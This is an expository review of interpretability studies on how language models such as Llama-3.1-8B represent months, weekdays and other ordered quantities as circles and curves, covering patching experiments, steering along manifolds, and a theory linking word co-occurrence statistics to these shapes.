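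The model's mistakes already suggested that it doesn't simply rotate. With the months numbered from 1 for January to 12 for December, it answered every month question correctly when the month and the duration added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the answer wrapped past December. A rotation would treat four months after January and four months after November alike. Accuracy also fell as the sums grew, from 68% on the second cycle to 31% on the third.

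To find where the addition happens, the team used distributed alignment search, which finds a subspace by training. Take the questions "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a subspace holds the month, moving its contents from the first question to the second should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. The swap is

h′ = h + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh)

where h is the hidden state for the second question, h₂ the one for the first, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Training adjusts these directions, but not the model, until the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. The team trained separate subspaces for the month, the duration and the answer on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task, and tested them on 512 others.

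At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month succeeded in 93% of tests and swapping the duration in about 98%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the month had fallen by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer succeeded in 85% of tests. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern. In plain addition, the sum was also easy to swap after layer 18, although the two inputs were harder to separate before it. The model therefore seems to combine the inputs in the same MLP for all four tasks.

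A model that added months by rotation should have the answer on a twelve-month circle at that point. Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle at the month token across layers, but at the last token they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This result alone doesn't rule out an earlier circle, because their probes searched only the top five principal components, where the answer circle in Mistral had also been invisible until the regression removed the inputs.

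The table shows August plus six calculated on several circles, with positions given as fractions of a full turn. The last column lists the sums that share the final position, within the experiment's range of 2 to 36.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum | Sums at this position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even sums |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
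| 20 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 14 |
| 12 (the year) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2, 14, 26 |

On the twelve-month circle, 14 and 2 are the same point, so that circle gives February directly. The other circles together give 14, which the model still has to convert into February. If the hidden state after layer 18 contains 14 and not only February, moving it into an addition prompt should make the model output 14.

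### Moving a sum from one task to another

When Feucht and colleagues patched the answer from "six months after August" into addition prompts at layer 18, the model tended to output 14. They used the subspaces already found for the two tasks, without training new ones on mixed pairs. Across all month questions, the patched model produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made a month more likely as the output. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they led to different numbers after patching, which a pure twelve-month circle could not explain.

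The extra 100 is also consistent with the model representing numbers on circles. The team identified circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Month questions never involve sums above 36, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds.

For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patched addition prompt still gave the right sum (here 30) in 63% of tests. Many of the mistakes therefore happen when the model converts the sum to a month, which also explains why it has so much trouble with answers beyond December.

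The reverse patch also worked. Moving the answer from "6+8=" into a month question produced February, and across all sums up to 24, the patch succeeded about as often as the model answers equivalent questions without patching. The success rate was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

The team then trained probes for the number circles on addition prompts alone and applied them to the cyclic tasks. At layer 18, the months, weekdays and hours formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Moving the hidden states to a chosen sum on these circles generally changed the answer as expected, but the team had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius. The intervention worked well on prompts asking which month is seven months after January, but mostly failed when the prompt asked for three months after. The circles seem to be important, but later layers seem to use other information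 too.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which MLPs turn two number helices into a helix for the sum. Feucht and colleagues found a large part of that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace for the sum, a total of 28, or about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. All but one of the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28, and the exception was a neuron for hours.

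The table gives the model's accuracy with the MLP intact, with these neurons set to zero, and with all the other neurons in that MLP set to zero. The three cyclic tasks cover durations of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
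| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Each neuron belongs to a group with a single period. For example, neurons in the period-5 group respond to their inputs in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and they write to the plane of the period-5 circle. Their output vectors add up to a vector that points roughly at the sum's position on that circle.

Adding angles requires multiplying numbers from the two inputs, and Llama's MLPs include a multiplication. Each neuron takes two dot products with the hidden state, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In many of the 28 neurons, one dot product depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the duration. In one period-5 neuron, the first is large when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the duration leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Both can be large only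 if the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

Other neurons respond to both inputs in both dot products. Two of these track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to the months next to the correct month. So the short circles help separate neighbouring answers, as the helix's circles do in GPT-J.

Removing the 28 neurons clearly harms weekday calculations, but the evidence that the model computes a definite sum and then converts it is much stronger for months. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into addition, the resulting numbers were four higher than they expected with Monday as 1, as if Monday were 5. But moving along the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. English has no standard numbering of the days, and they say they don't know which one the model uses.

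### The circle as an input to addition

The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different places in the prompt. Engels and colleagues changed the token that names the day or month, and Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model forms the sum. The model can use the month circle to identify the month as August even if it then adds with other circles.

The model would still have to convert August's point into the number 8. No linear map from the month circle to the period-10 circle can do this for every month, because January and November, as 1 and 11, share a position on the period-10 circle, and any linear map that sent both to the same point would flatten the month circle onto a line. An MLP could do it, because a threshold can separate each month from the others. Changing August to September in an early layer would then change the number from 8 to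 9 and the answer from February to March. Neither team has traced this conversion, or the later one from 14 to February.

The timing is also consistent with this. Engels and colleagues looked for the answer as a month and found it forming around layers 20 to 25 of Llama 3 8B. Their search would have missed the number 14 at layer 18.

The paper's central experimental claim still holds. The circle at the day or month token encodes which day or month it is, and the rest of the model uses that information. The abstract's broader claim, that these circles are the fundamental unit of computation in the tasks, does not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, which adds using number circles. The paper's guess about a trigonometric algorithm was partly right, since the neurons do seem to add angles, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12.

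It is unclear how far this extends to the models in the first study. Feucht and colleagues examined only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral might still add by rotating the weekday circle. Llama 3 8B is more closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, but the two models' accuracy differed greatly. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 month prompts that wrap past December, while Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered about two-thirds of the equivalent questions. Llama-3.1-8B did better on weekdays, scoring 92% to Llama 3 8B's 59%.

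Some of these differences may come from the wording. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on months fell from 81% to 51% when the question was about a birthday, and to 19% when it was about a pregnancy. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy with every wording, so the same neurons matter even where the model does badly. The experiments tested only counting forward, and a model might use the month circle more directly to count backwards or to find the gap between two months.

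### Training a model towards an ideal shape

If a model calculates with number circles, making the circles neater might make it calculate better. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They added a small set of trainable weights at layer 4 and left the rest of the model fixed. Training pulled the average layer-18 hidden state for each month and each duration towards its ideal position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. A second loss term controlled how widely individual prompts scattered around these averages. The training signal did not include the correct answers.

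The test had 1,074 month questions with sums up to 96, and the training used only those with sums up to 24. With the best settings for each method, accuracy over the full test rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the correct answers (71.9%). When the team instead chose the settings by their results on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

The controls help to show which part of the target mattered:

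| Training target | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No extra training | 36.3% |
| Ideal circles in the number planes | 73.3% |
| The model's own averages in those planes, spread further apart | 61.9% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Ideal circles with the numbers shuffled | 10.2% |

The choice of planes and the order of the numbers on the circles both matter. The circular shape adds about 13 percentage points over a line. But much of the improvement doesn't require a full set of circles, since training on the period-2 plane alone, which only separates odd from even, gave 63.0%. The study supports Feucht and colleagues' account of the months task, but doesn't test whether a neater twelve-month circle would also help.

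The neater circles alone did not explain the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the trained model's positions in the supervised planes into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, which mainly encoded the sum, raised it to 68.9%. The supervised planes held the month and the duration. Copying those positions may have come too late, since the model combines the two at layer 18. The new weights act much earlier, so they could give the MLP cleaner inputs and let it produce a cleaner sum.

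The same study also tested line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve in this task, and Todd and colleagues found a similar curve, a helix, at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model depends on the three-dimensional subspace that contains most of the helix. Removing it raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines of up to 150 characters, while removing three random dimensions made no difference.

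Training the hidden states for character counts towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters across line widths of up to 300. Training a linear probe's output to match the character count, a much simpler target with no helix, worked almost as well, reducing the error to 7.9. As with the months, copying the neater helix into the original model achieved little, with an error of 12.9. Ordinary training on line breaks worked best, reducing the error to 4.6, although the hidden states fit the ideal helix only slightly better than before (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training towards the helix).

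## Intervention: whether the space between two days carries meaning

Most interventions on the day circle moved a hidden state from one day's position to another's. But the circle also includes gaps of about 51 degrees between neighboring days, where the plots show no days. Researchers draw the circle by joining seven points, so its shape alone doesn't show whether a position a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday has any meaning.

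The circle may represent a continuous quantity, presumably time, of which the seven days are just the values that text mentions most. Or the model may have seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call the first view the continuous manifold assumption in *Spokes, Not a Ring*.

If the circle is continuous, some inputs, such as "late on Monday" or a sentence that could mean either Monday or Tuesday, should produce hidden states in the gaps between days. Steering a hidden state around the circle at a steady pace should also change the output at a steady pace. If there are only seven states, the gaps should stay empty, and the output should barely change near a day and then switch quickly on the way to the next.

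### Very early and very late

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for every day of the week. They projected the hidden states from layer 30 onto the top two principal components of the plain day names.

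The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. A continuous circle of time would produce this order, but the only evidence is a plot. The plot doesn't include phrases unrelated to time for comparison, and the team did not test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

### A circle in the output probabilities

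Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day is four days after Monday, and took the hidden state at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They reduced these hidden states to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer. Then they joined the seven averages with a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through each point and fills in the gaps.

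They did the same with the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of the seven days, with an eighth number for all other tokens together. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two such lists are:

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose the model always assigns 80% probability to the correct day and 10% to each of its neighbours. The lists for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.66 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.95, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. The small probabilities on neighbouring days are enough to order the days around a loop. The team found such a loop in the space of output probabilities, and they regard this second circle as a new discovery.

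Next, Wurgaft and colleagues took pairs of points and correlated their distance along the hidden-state curve with their distance along the output curve. They then repeated this with straight-line distances between the hidden states. They also tested letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves. The last two columns of the table show how far the outputs strayed from the output curve in a steering experiment, so lower is better.

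| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered in a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The high correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look. Both curves join the same days in the same order, so the distance along either one mostly reflects the number of steps between days. The extra points between the days came from the fitted curves rather than from runs of the model. The correlations therefore show that the two circles have similar spacing, but not that a hidden state between two days produces an output between the same two days.

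### Steering along the curve or across it

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the space between two days carries meaning by moving the last token's hidden state from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. They averaged the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. When they followed the curve, the probability passed through the days in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the task was higher than that of any single day. This fits the geometry, because a straight line between distant days passes close to the centre of the circle, where no day lies.

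Across the four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight paths as on the curved ones. Some of this may be because steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's hidden state, while straight-line steering replaced the whole hidden state. A fairer comparison would have replaced the same part in both cases.

The team also worked backwards from a chosen path along the output curve, searching for hidden states that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and bent it towards the hidden-state curve. For weekdays, that curve accounted for 77% of the variation along the resulting path, compared with 42% for a straight line.

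Points between the days also work for steering free text. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) picked random points on a curve through the days, so nearly all of them fell between days. They mixed these points into a model's hidden states while it answered unrelated requests. A second language model graded whether the answers mentioned days, read fluently and followed the request, and the team combined these grades with a measure of how much of the week the answers covered. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93 out of 2, the best of the methods tested, and it still scored 1.84 when fitted without some of the days.

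A model that treated each point as the nearest day would also do well, so this doesn't show that the gaps have a meaning of their own. The curve wasn't always better than simpler shapes, either. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71, while random points from a flat subspace centred on the average of the days scored up to 1.81.

### Steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Llama-3.1-8B, but steered the model much earlier, at the day's own token after layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and measured the effects at the full stop. Arithmetic questions push the model to answer with a day, which could make any representation look discrete. Day names received 74% of the next-token probability after arithmetic questions and 2% after the sentences used here.

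Equal steps around the circle now barely changed the output while the hidden state was near a day, but changed it quickly in the gaps between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The contrast between days and gaps also grew from layer to layer after an early intervention, so it doesn't arise only in the final conversion to probabilities. The team found the same difference between early steering at the day token and late steering at the answer position when they used the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues.

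To identify positions that occur naturally, they also measured how much a tiny change to the layer 2 hidden state alters the one at layer 28. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, describes regions of hidden-state space where small changes have little effect, separated by boundaries where the output changes rapidly. Its test moves a hidden state in 50 steps along a straight line from one prompt's hidden state to another's. If natural hidden states lie in such stable regions, low sensitivity suggests that a position occurs naturally.

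The Jacobian is a matrix of how fast each entry of the later hidden state changes with each entry of the earlier one. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives a single sensitivity across all directions. Gupta and colleagues computed this sensitivity on a grid of 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, and found seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity continued outwards past the circle, like the spokes of a wheel. The table compares the sensitivity between days with the sensitivity at them as a ratio, so 1 means no difference.

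| Model | Changes along the curve | Changes towards or away from the centre | Changes in a random direction off the circle | All directions together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The first column is strong evidence of a step-like response in Llama and Mistral. The argument that the gaps are unnatural positions depends more on the other columns, because an unfamiliar hidden state should be fragile in every direction. The differences in those columns are small, and they disappear in GPT-2 XL.

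The steps might also arise because the vocabulary has seven day names and nothing in between. To check this, the team removed 14 day-name tokens from the output. The effect became much weaker, but its seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to days, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' vectors than those of random tokens were.

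### Looking for inputs that fall in the gaps

The gaps between days could most obviously represent time of day. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and recorded the hidden state at the day's name. If each day occupied a seventh of the circle with noon in the middle, midnight would be about 26 degrees from the day's usual position. The largest shift they found was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

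The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times closer to the previous day. But phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size, so the shifts may have little to do with time. The model clearly represented the time, but not on the circle, as 99.8% of the variation between the average hidden states for different hours lay outside the circle's plane.

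The team then steered the day's hidden state in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", where the model has to predict an hour. Moving the state up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it the same distance along the direction that separates late from early times, after removing that direction's component along the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses information about the time of day, but it doesn't seem to get it from the day's position on the circle.

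The space between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day the text means. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day over the other. They took the hidden state at the final full stop because the model has read both days by then.

As the wording became more balanced, the points moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle towards the other day. When the wording was evenly split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence indicated only one day. For days two apart, the points' typical angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the second day, most points lay on that day's spoke. Averaging all the points for an evenly split sentence would have been misleading, because the average of two clusters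 can lie in a gap with few points.

Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly, so the result is weakest for the gaps that matter most.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty varies off the circle. Llama 3.1 70B gave less certain answers to questions with longer durations. When the team grouped these questions by duration, each group formed its own circle, and the circles together formed a curved cylinder. Steering around any one circle still moved the answer through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on the circles for longer durations.

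Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. They collected 49,678 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and took the hidden state at that name after layer 28. They used 16,879 excerpts to find the plane of the circle and the rest for the analysis.

At first, many points lay in the gaps between days. Points for a single day typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. To find out why, the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The typical distance fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven clear clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle. A point between Monday and Tuesday could therefore represent a Monday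 whose context had shifted the whole circle.

This is a clever control, but the excerpts end at the day, so the search covers only information that comes before it. That leaves out phrases like "Monday night", a very common way to give a time in English, because the model processes "Monday" before "night".

### Weighing the two cases

The steering results conflict less than they seem to. When the intervention is at the last token in layer 28, only a few layers remain before the model computes its scores. Suppose one final vector gives Tuesday a score of 10 and Wednesday 6, and another gives the reverse. Because each score is a dot product, the vector halfway between them gives both days a score of 8 and equal probabilities. This happens whether or not the model can represent anything between Tuesday and Wednesday. So smooth steering near the output may mainly reflect how the model turns vectors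 into scores, as Gupta and colleagues also argue.

The hidden states that Wurgaft and colleagues used are not continuous either. They fitted their curve to seven averages, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes seven clusters in a rough circle in both spaces. Following the curve is still a better way to move probability from one day to another than cutting across it, which is their main practical point.

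The step-like response at layer 2 could occur even if the hidden state varies continuously, because later layers could round it to the nearest day. A model might do this if it had to turn the day into a number before adding. Low sensitivity is also an imperfect sign of a natural hidden state. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes the stable regions, and that the scores of day names account for a substantial part of their pattern. Finally, the spline is only a guess at the path from Monday to Tuesday, and natural intermediate states could lie on a different one.

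The tests of time and natural text are more convincing because they don't depend on the sensitivity measure. The time experiment is the strongest. The circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, although the test could clearly have shown one, while a direction off the circle did affect the hour. For now, weekdays are better described as seven states in a ring.

The ring is still there, with the days in calendar order. The interventions in which Engels and colleagues replaced one day with another are also unaffected, because they moved hidden states to positions where days belong. But the early and late phrases are no longer good evidence that the circle represents continuous time.

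Weekdays are also an unusually hard case for continuity, because people normally write about Monday or Tuesday and have no everyday name for a point between them. A model that represented weekdays as separate states would match this usage, and could still represent other quantities continuously.

### Quantities with real intermediate values

The space between two values is more likely to carry meaning for the average of a list of numbers than for days, because an average of 350 is as natural as one of 300 or 400. In their study of number distributions in Llama-3.2-1B, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe for each of several averages and found that they could construct the probe for 350 from those for its neighbours without retraining. This shows that the probes vary smoothly, but not that the gaps contain natural hidden states. The same kind of construction works on an evenly spaced day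 circle, where the average of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points exactly towards Tuesday.

The stronger argument is that researchers can give the model lists with any average. But the team steered only the last layer, so the smooth results could again come from the conversion to scores. The path chosen with the probes also kept the spread of the predicted numbers close to its intended value for only part of the range, from about 300 to 500.

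Wurgaft and colleagues tested a physical quantity in a small video model, which they trained to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. The car passes through every position between two others, so intermediate hidden states do occur. Steering along the curve made the car move smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering in a straight line blurred it and then made it jump. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. The predicted frames are better evidence than this comparison, which is partly circular because they calculated the output probabilities from distances between the same hidden states.

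Colour would be an especially useful test because hue is both circular and continuous. Researchers have already studied it in image models. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that an image's hue corresponds roughly to an angle in a plane of the image generator's internal space, with a circular correlation of −0.69 (the minus sign means that the angle runs in the opposite direction to hue). *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) places six reference hues on a rough circle in another image generator and finds the hues between them by interpolating the angle.

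Images are an easier case than text, however. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, a study of models that answer questions about images, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) point out that a photograph can show any shade, while the word "yellow" always starts out as the same vector.

Gupta and colleagues leave colour in language models to future work. Temperature would also be suitable, because text contains many intermediate values. A researcher could fit a curve to the hidden states for 10, 20 and 30 degrees, check whether the states for 14 and 17 degrees fall in the right places on it, and then steer to those places at an early layer. If the model's descriptions of the weather changed gradually, the abrupt changes between weekdays would probably come from the week itself. If the descriptions changed abruptly halfway between the fitted temperatures, early steering might produce abrupt changes even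 for a continuous quantity, and those between weekdays would be much weaker evidence for seven separate states.

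## Theory and controlled training: how text statistics produce circles

GPT-2 has clear calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic, so the need to do arithmetic can't fully explain why the circles form. Another possible explanation is that models learn which words occur together. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and that alone might lead a model to arrange the months in a circle.

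### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into a theory that predicts the shape from word counts. The theory applies to word vectors like those of word2vec, a popular method from 2013. Each word gets one fixed vector, and training uses only how often pairs of words occur close together. If P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the frequency with which i and j occur near each other, the normalised co-occurrence of the pair is

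M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entry in M for two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance would produce, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Karkada and others showed in 2025 that training roughly makes the dot product of two word vectors match their entry in M. When the vectors have too few dimensions to match every entry, they keep the strongest patterns in M. These patterns are eigenvectors of M, which are vectors that M only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue.

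The central assumption is translation symmetry. For words such as the months, this means that P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · C(distance), so M depends only on how far apart the two months are. For example, the entry for January and March is the same as the entry for June and August. The basic theorem also assumes evenly spaced values, enough dimensions to reproduce M, and no negative eigenvalues. For a cycle such as the year, the eigenvectors of M are then sines and cosines.

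### Seven days worked through

Suppose the entries for the days of the week are 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart, and 0.2 for days three apart. Monday's row is then 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, and each of the other rows is the same list shifted along, with entries moved past the end returning to the start.

One candidate eigenvector is a cosine that completes one wave per week: 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901, −0.223, 0.623. Multiplying it by Monday's row gives

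1 + 2(0.6)(0.623) + 2(0.3)(−0.223) + 2(0.2)(−0.901) ≈ 1.25

and Tuesday's row gives 0.78, which is 1.25 times Tuesday's original 0.623. The same factor works for all seven days, so 1.25 is an eigenvalue. The matching sine has the same eigenvalue, and the two together give each day a position in a plane.

| Waves per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variation around the mean | Order of the days around the circle |
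| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.20 | None | All days at one point |
| 1 | 1.25, twice | 66% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.44, twice | 23% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.20, twice | 11% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that gives every day the same value, so PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. The leading pair of components is then the wave that completes one cycle over the week. It puts the days on a circle in calendar order, with a radius of √(2 × 1.25/7), or about 0.60. The faster waves put the days on two more circles, in other dimensions and in different orders.

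The days appear in calendar order because co-occurrence falls with distance, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. Translation symmetry alone guarantees the waves but not their relative strength. If we reverse the entries, so that neighbours get 0.2 and days three apart get 0.6, the eigenvalues for one, two and three waves become 0.03, 1.12 and 0.75. A PCA plot would still show a circle, but with Friday next to Monday.

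Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with separation in time, for both months and years. If the decay is slow, the variation along each wave is roughly proportional to one over the square of its frequency, so the second pair of waves, which has twice the frequency of the first, has about a quarter as much variation. This is enough to bend the circle of months into a saddle, which is visible only in three-dimensional plots.

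### Years, maps and linear probes

Years have two ends, so the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. If co-occurrence decays exponentially, the first component completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole range, depending on the rate of decay, and later components complete more. The top components trace an open arch, and the faster ones add ripples much like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve. The word vectors themselves contain these waves, so the arch is not just an artefact of the plot, although PCA produces such an arch for almost any ordered data.

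The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a year from a curve: a straight ramp can be built by adding sine waves of increasing frequency, and a probe can do this addition. Karkada and colleagues proved that for evenly spaced values on a cycle, a probe's squared error falls at least about as fast as one over the number of components. In two dimensions, halving the error bound takes about four times as many components, rather than twice as many. Places on a map are unevenly spaced, so the exact formulas no longer apply, but the patterns that vary most slowly across the map should still dominate. Modell's results for American places in Llama 2-7b are broadly consistent with this, since three functions of location were considerably easier to read than all the others.

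### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a loop, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. Pairs of components followed the predicted waves. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years far more heavily than others, which breaks the symmetry. The 365 dates of the year also followed the predicted curves when the team treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word.

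They found similar shapes in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Some differences came from how the model splits text. Each digit is a separate token, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states. For the American states, the team discarded the strongest pattern because it mostly separated one-token names from two-token names. "May" is out of place in the Wikipedia vectors because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when it appeared alone, but after "The month of the year is" it moved towards its proper position on the circle over successive layers, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't describe.

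One simplifying assumption is false for real text, since the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues showed that the waves still appear under a weaker assumption. Under that assumption, their formulas predict the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not the overall scale.

### Deleting the months' own co-occurrences

The circle of months can survive the deletion of data on how often months occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month-to-month entries in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the team left out "May"), and their dot products came close to the deleted values.

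The information survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a simplified model, Karkada and colleagues assigned every seasonal word a time of year when it is most common. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves then grow in proportion to the number of such words, so removing the 144 month-to-month entries has little effect when there are thousands of seasonal words. In a smaller test, again without those entries, the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

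This is the best causal evidence that word statistics produce the circle, although it comes from word vectors. The team edited the table of counts but did not retrain a language model on altered text, so the link to Gemma is inferred from the similarity of the shapes.

### Concepts as spaces with distances

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from concepts instead of word counts. They treat a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every pair. Dates form a circle on which 31 December is one day from 1 January, and years form a line segment.

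Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in hidden-state space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is also compact (roughly, bounded and including its end points), a standard theorem implies that the representation has the same topology as the concept. A circle of values becomes a closed loop, which may bend and stretch, and a segment becomes an open curve. Seven separate values become seven separate points, so the theorem implies a loop for weekdays only if the model treats the week as continuous. The evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't treat it that way.

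The second hypothesis concerns cosine similarity. For values close together, it should depend only on their distance d, through a smooth function g that decreases from zero:

cosine similarity = g(d²)

Two vectors of length one differ by a squared length of 2 − 2g(d²). Since g(0) is 1, this is approximately −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Each short step along the concept therefore corresponds to a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long in hidden-state space, and adding up the steps gives

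length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the concept

So distances along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends, but straight-line distances between far-apart points may not be.

Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colour names in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a whole text into one vector, and on years in GPT-2 small. Colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. The years were almost perfectly in order (rank correlation above 0.99), but distances along their curve did not match the number of years between them until the team measured years as log(2019 − year) (correlation 0.99). On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. For dates, ordinary calendar distance fit well (correlation 0.97), and the fit for colours was weaker.

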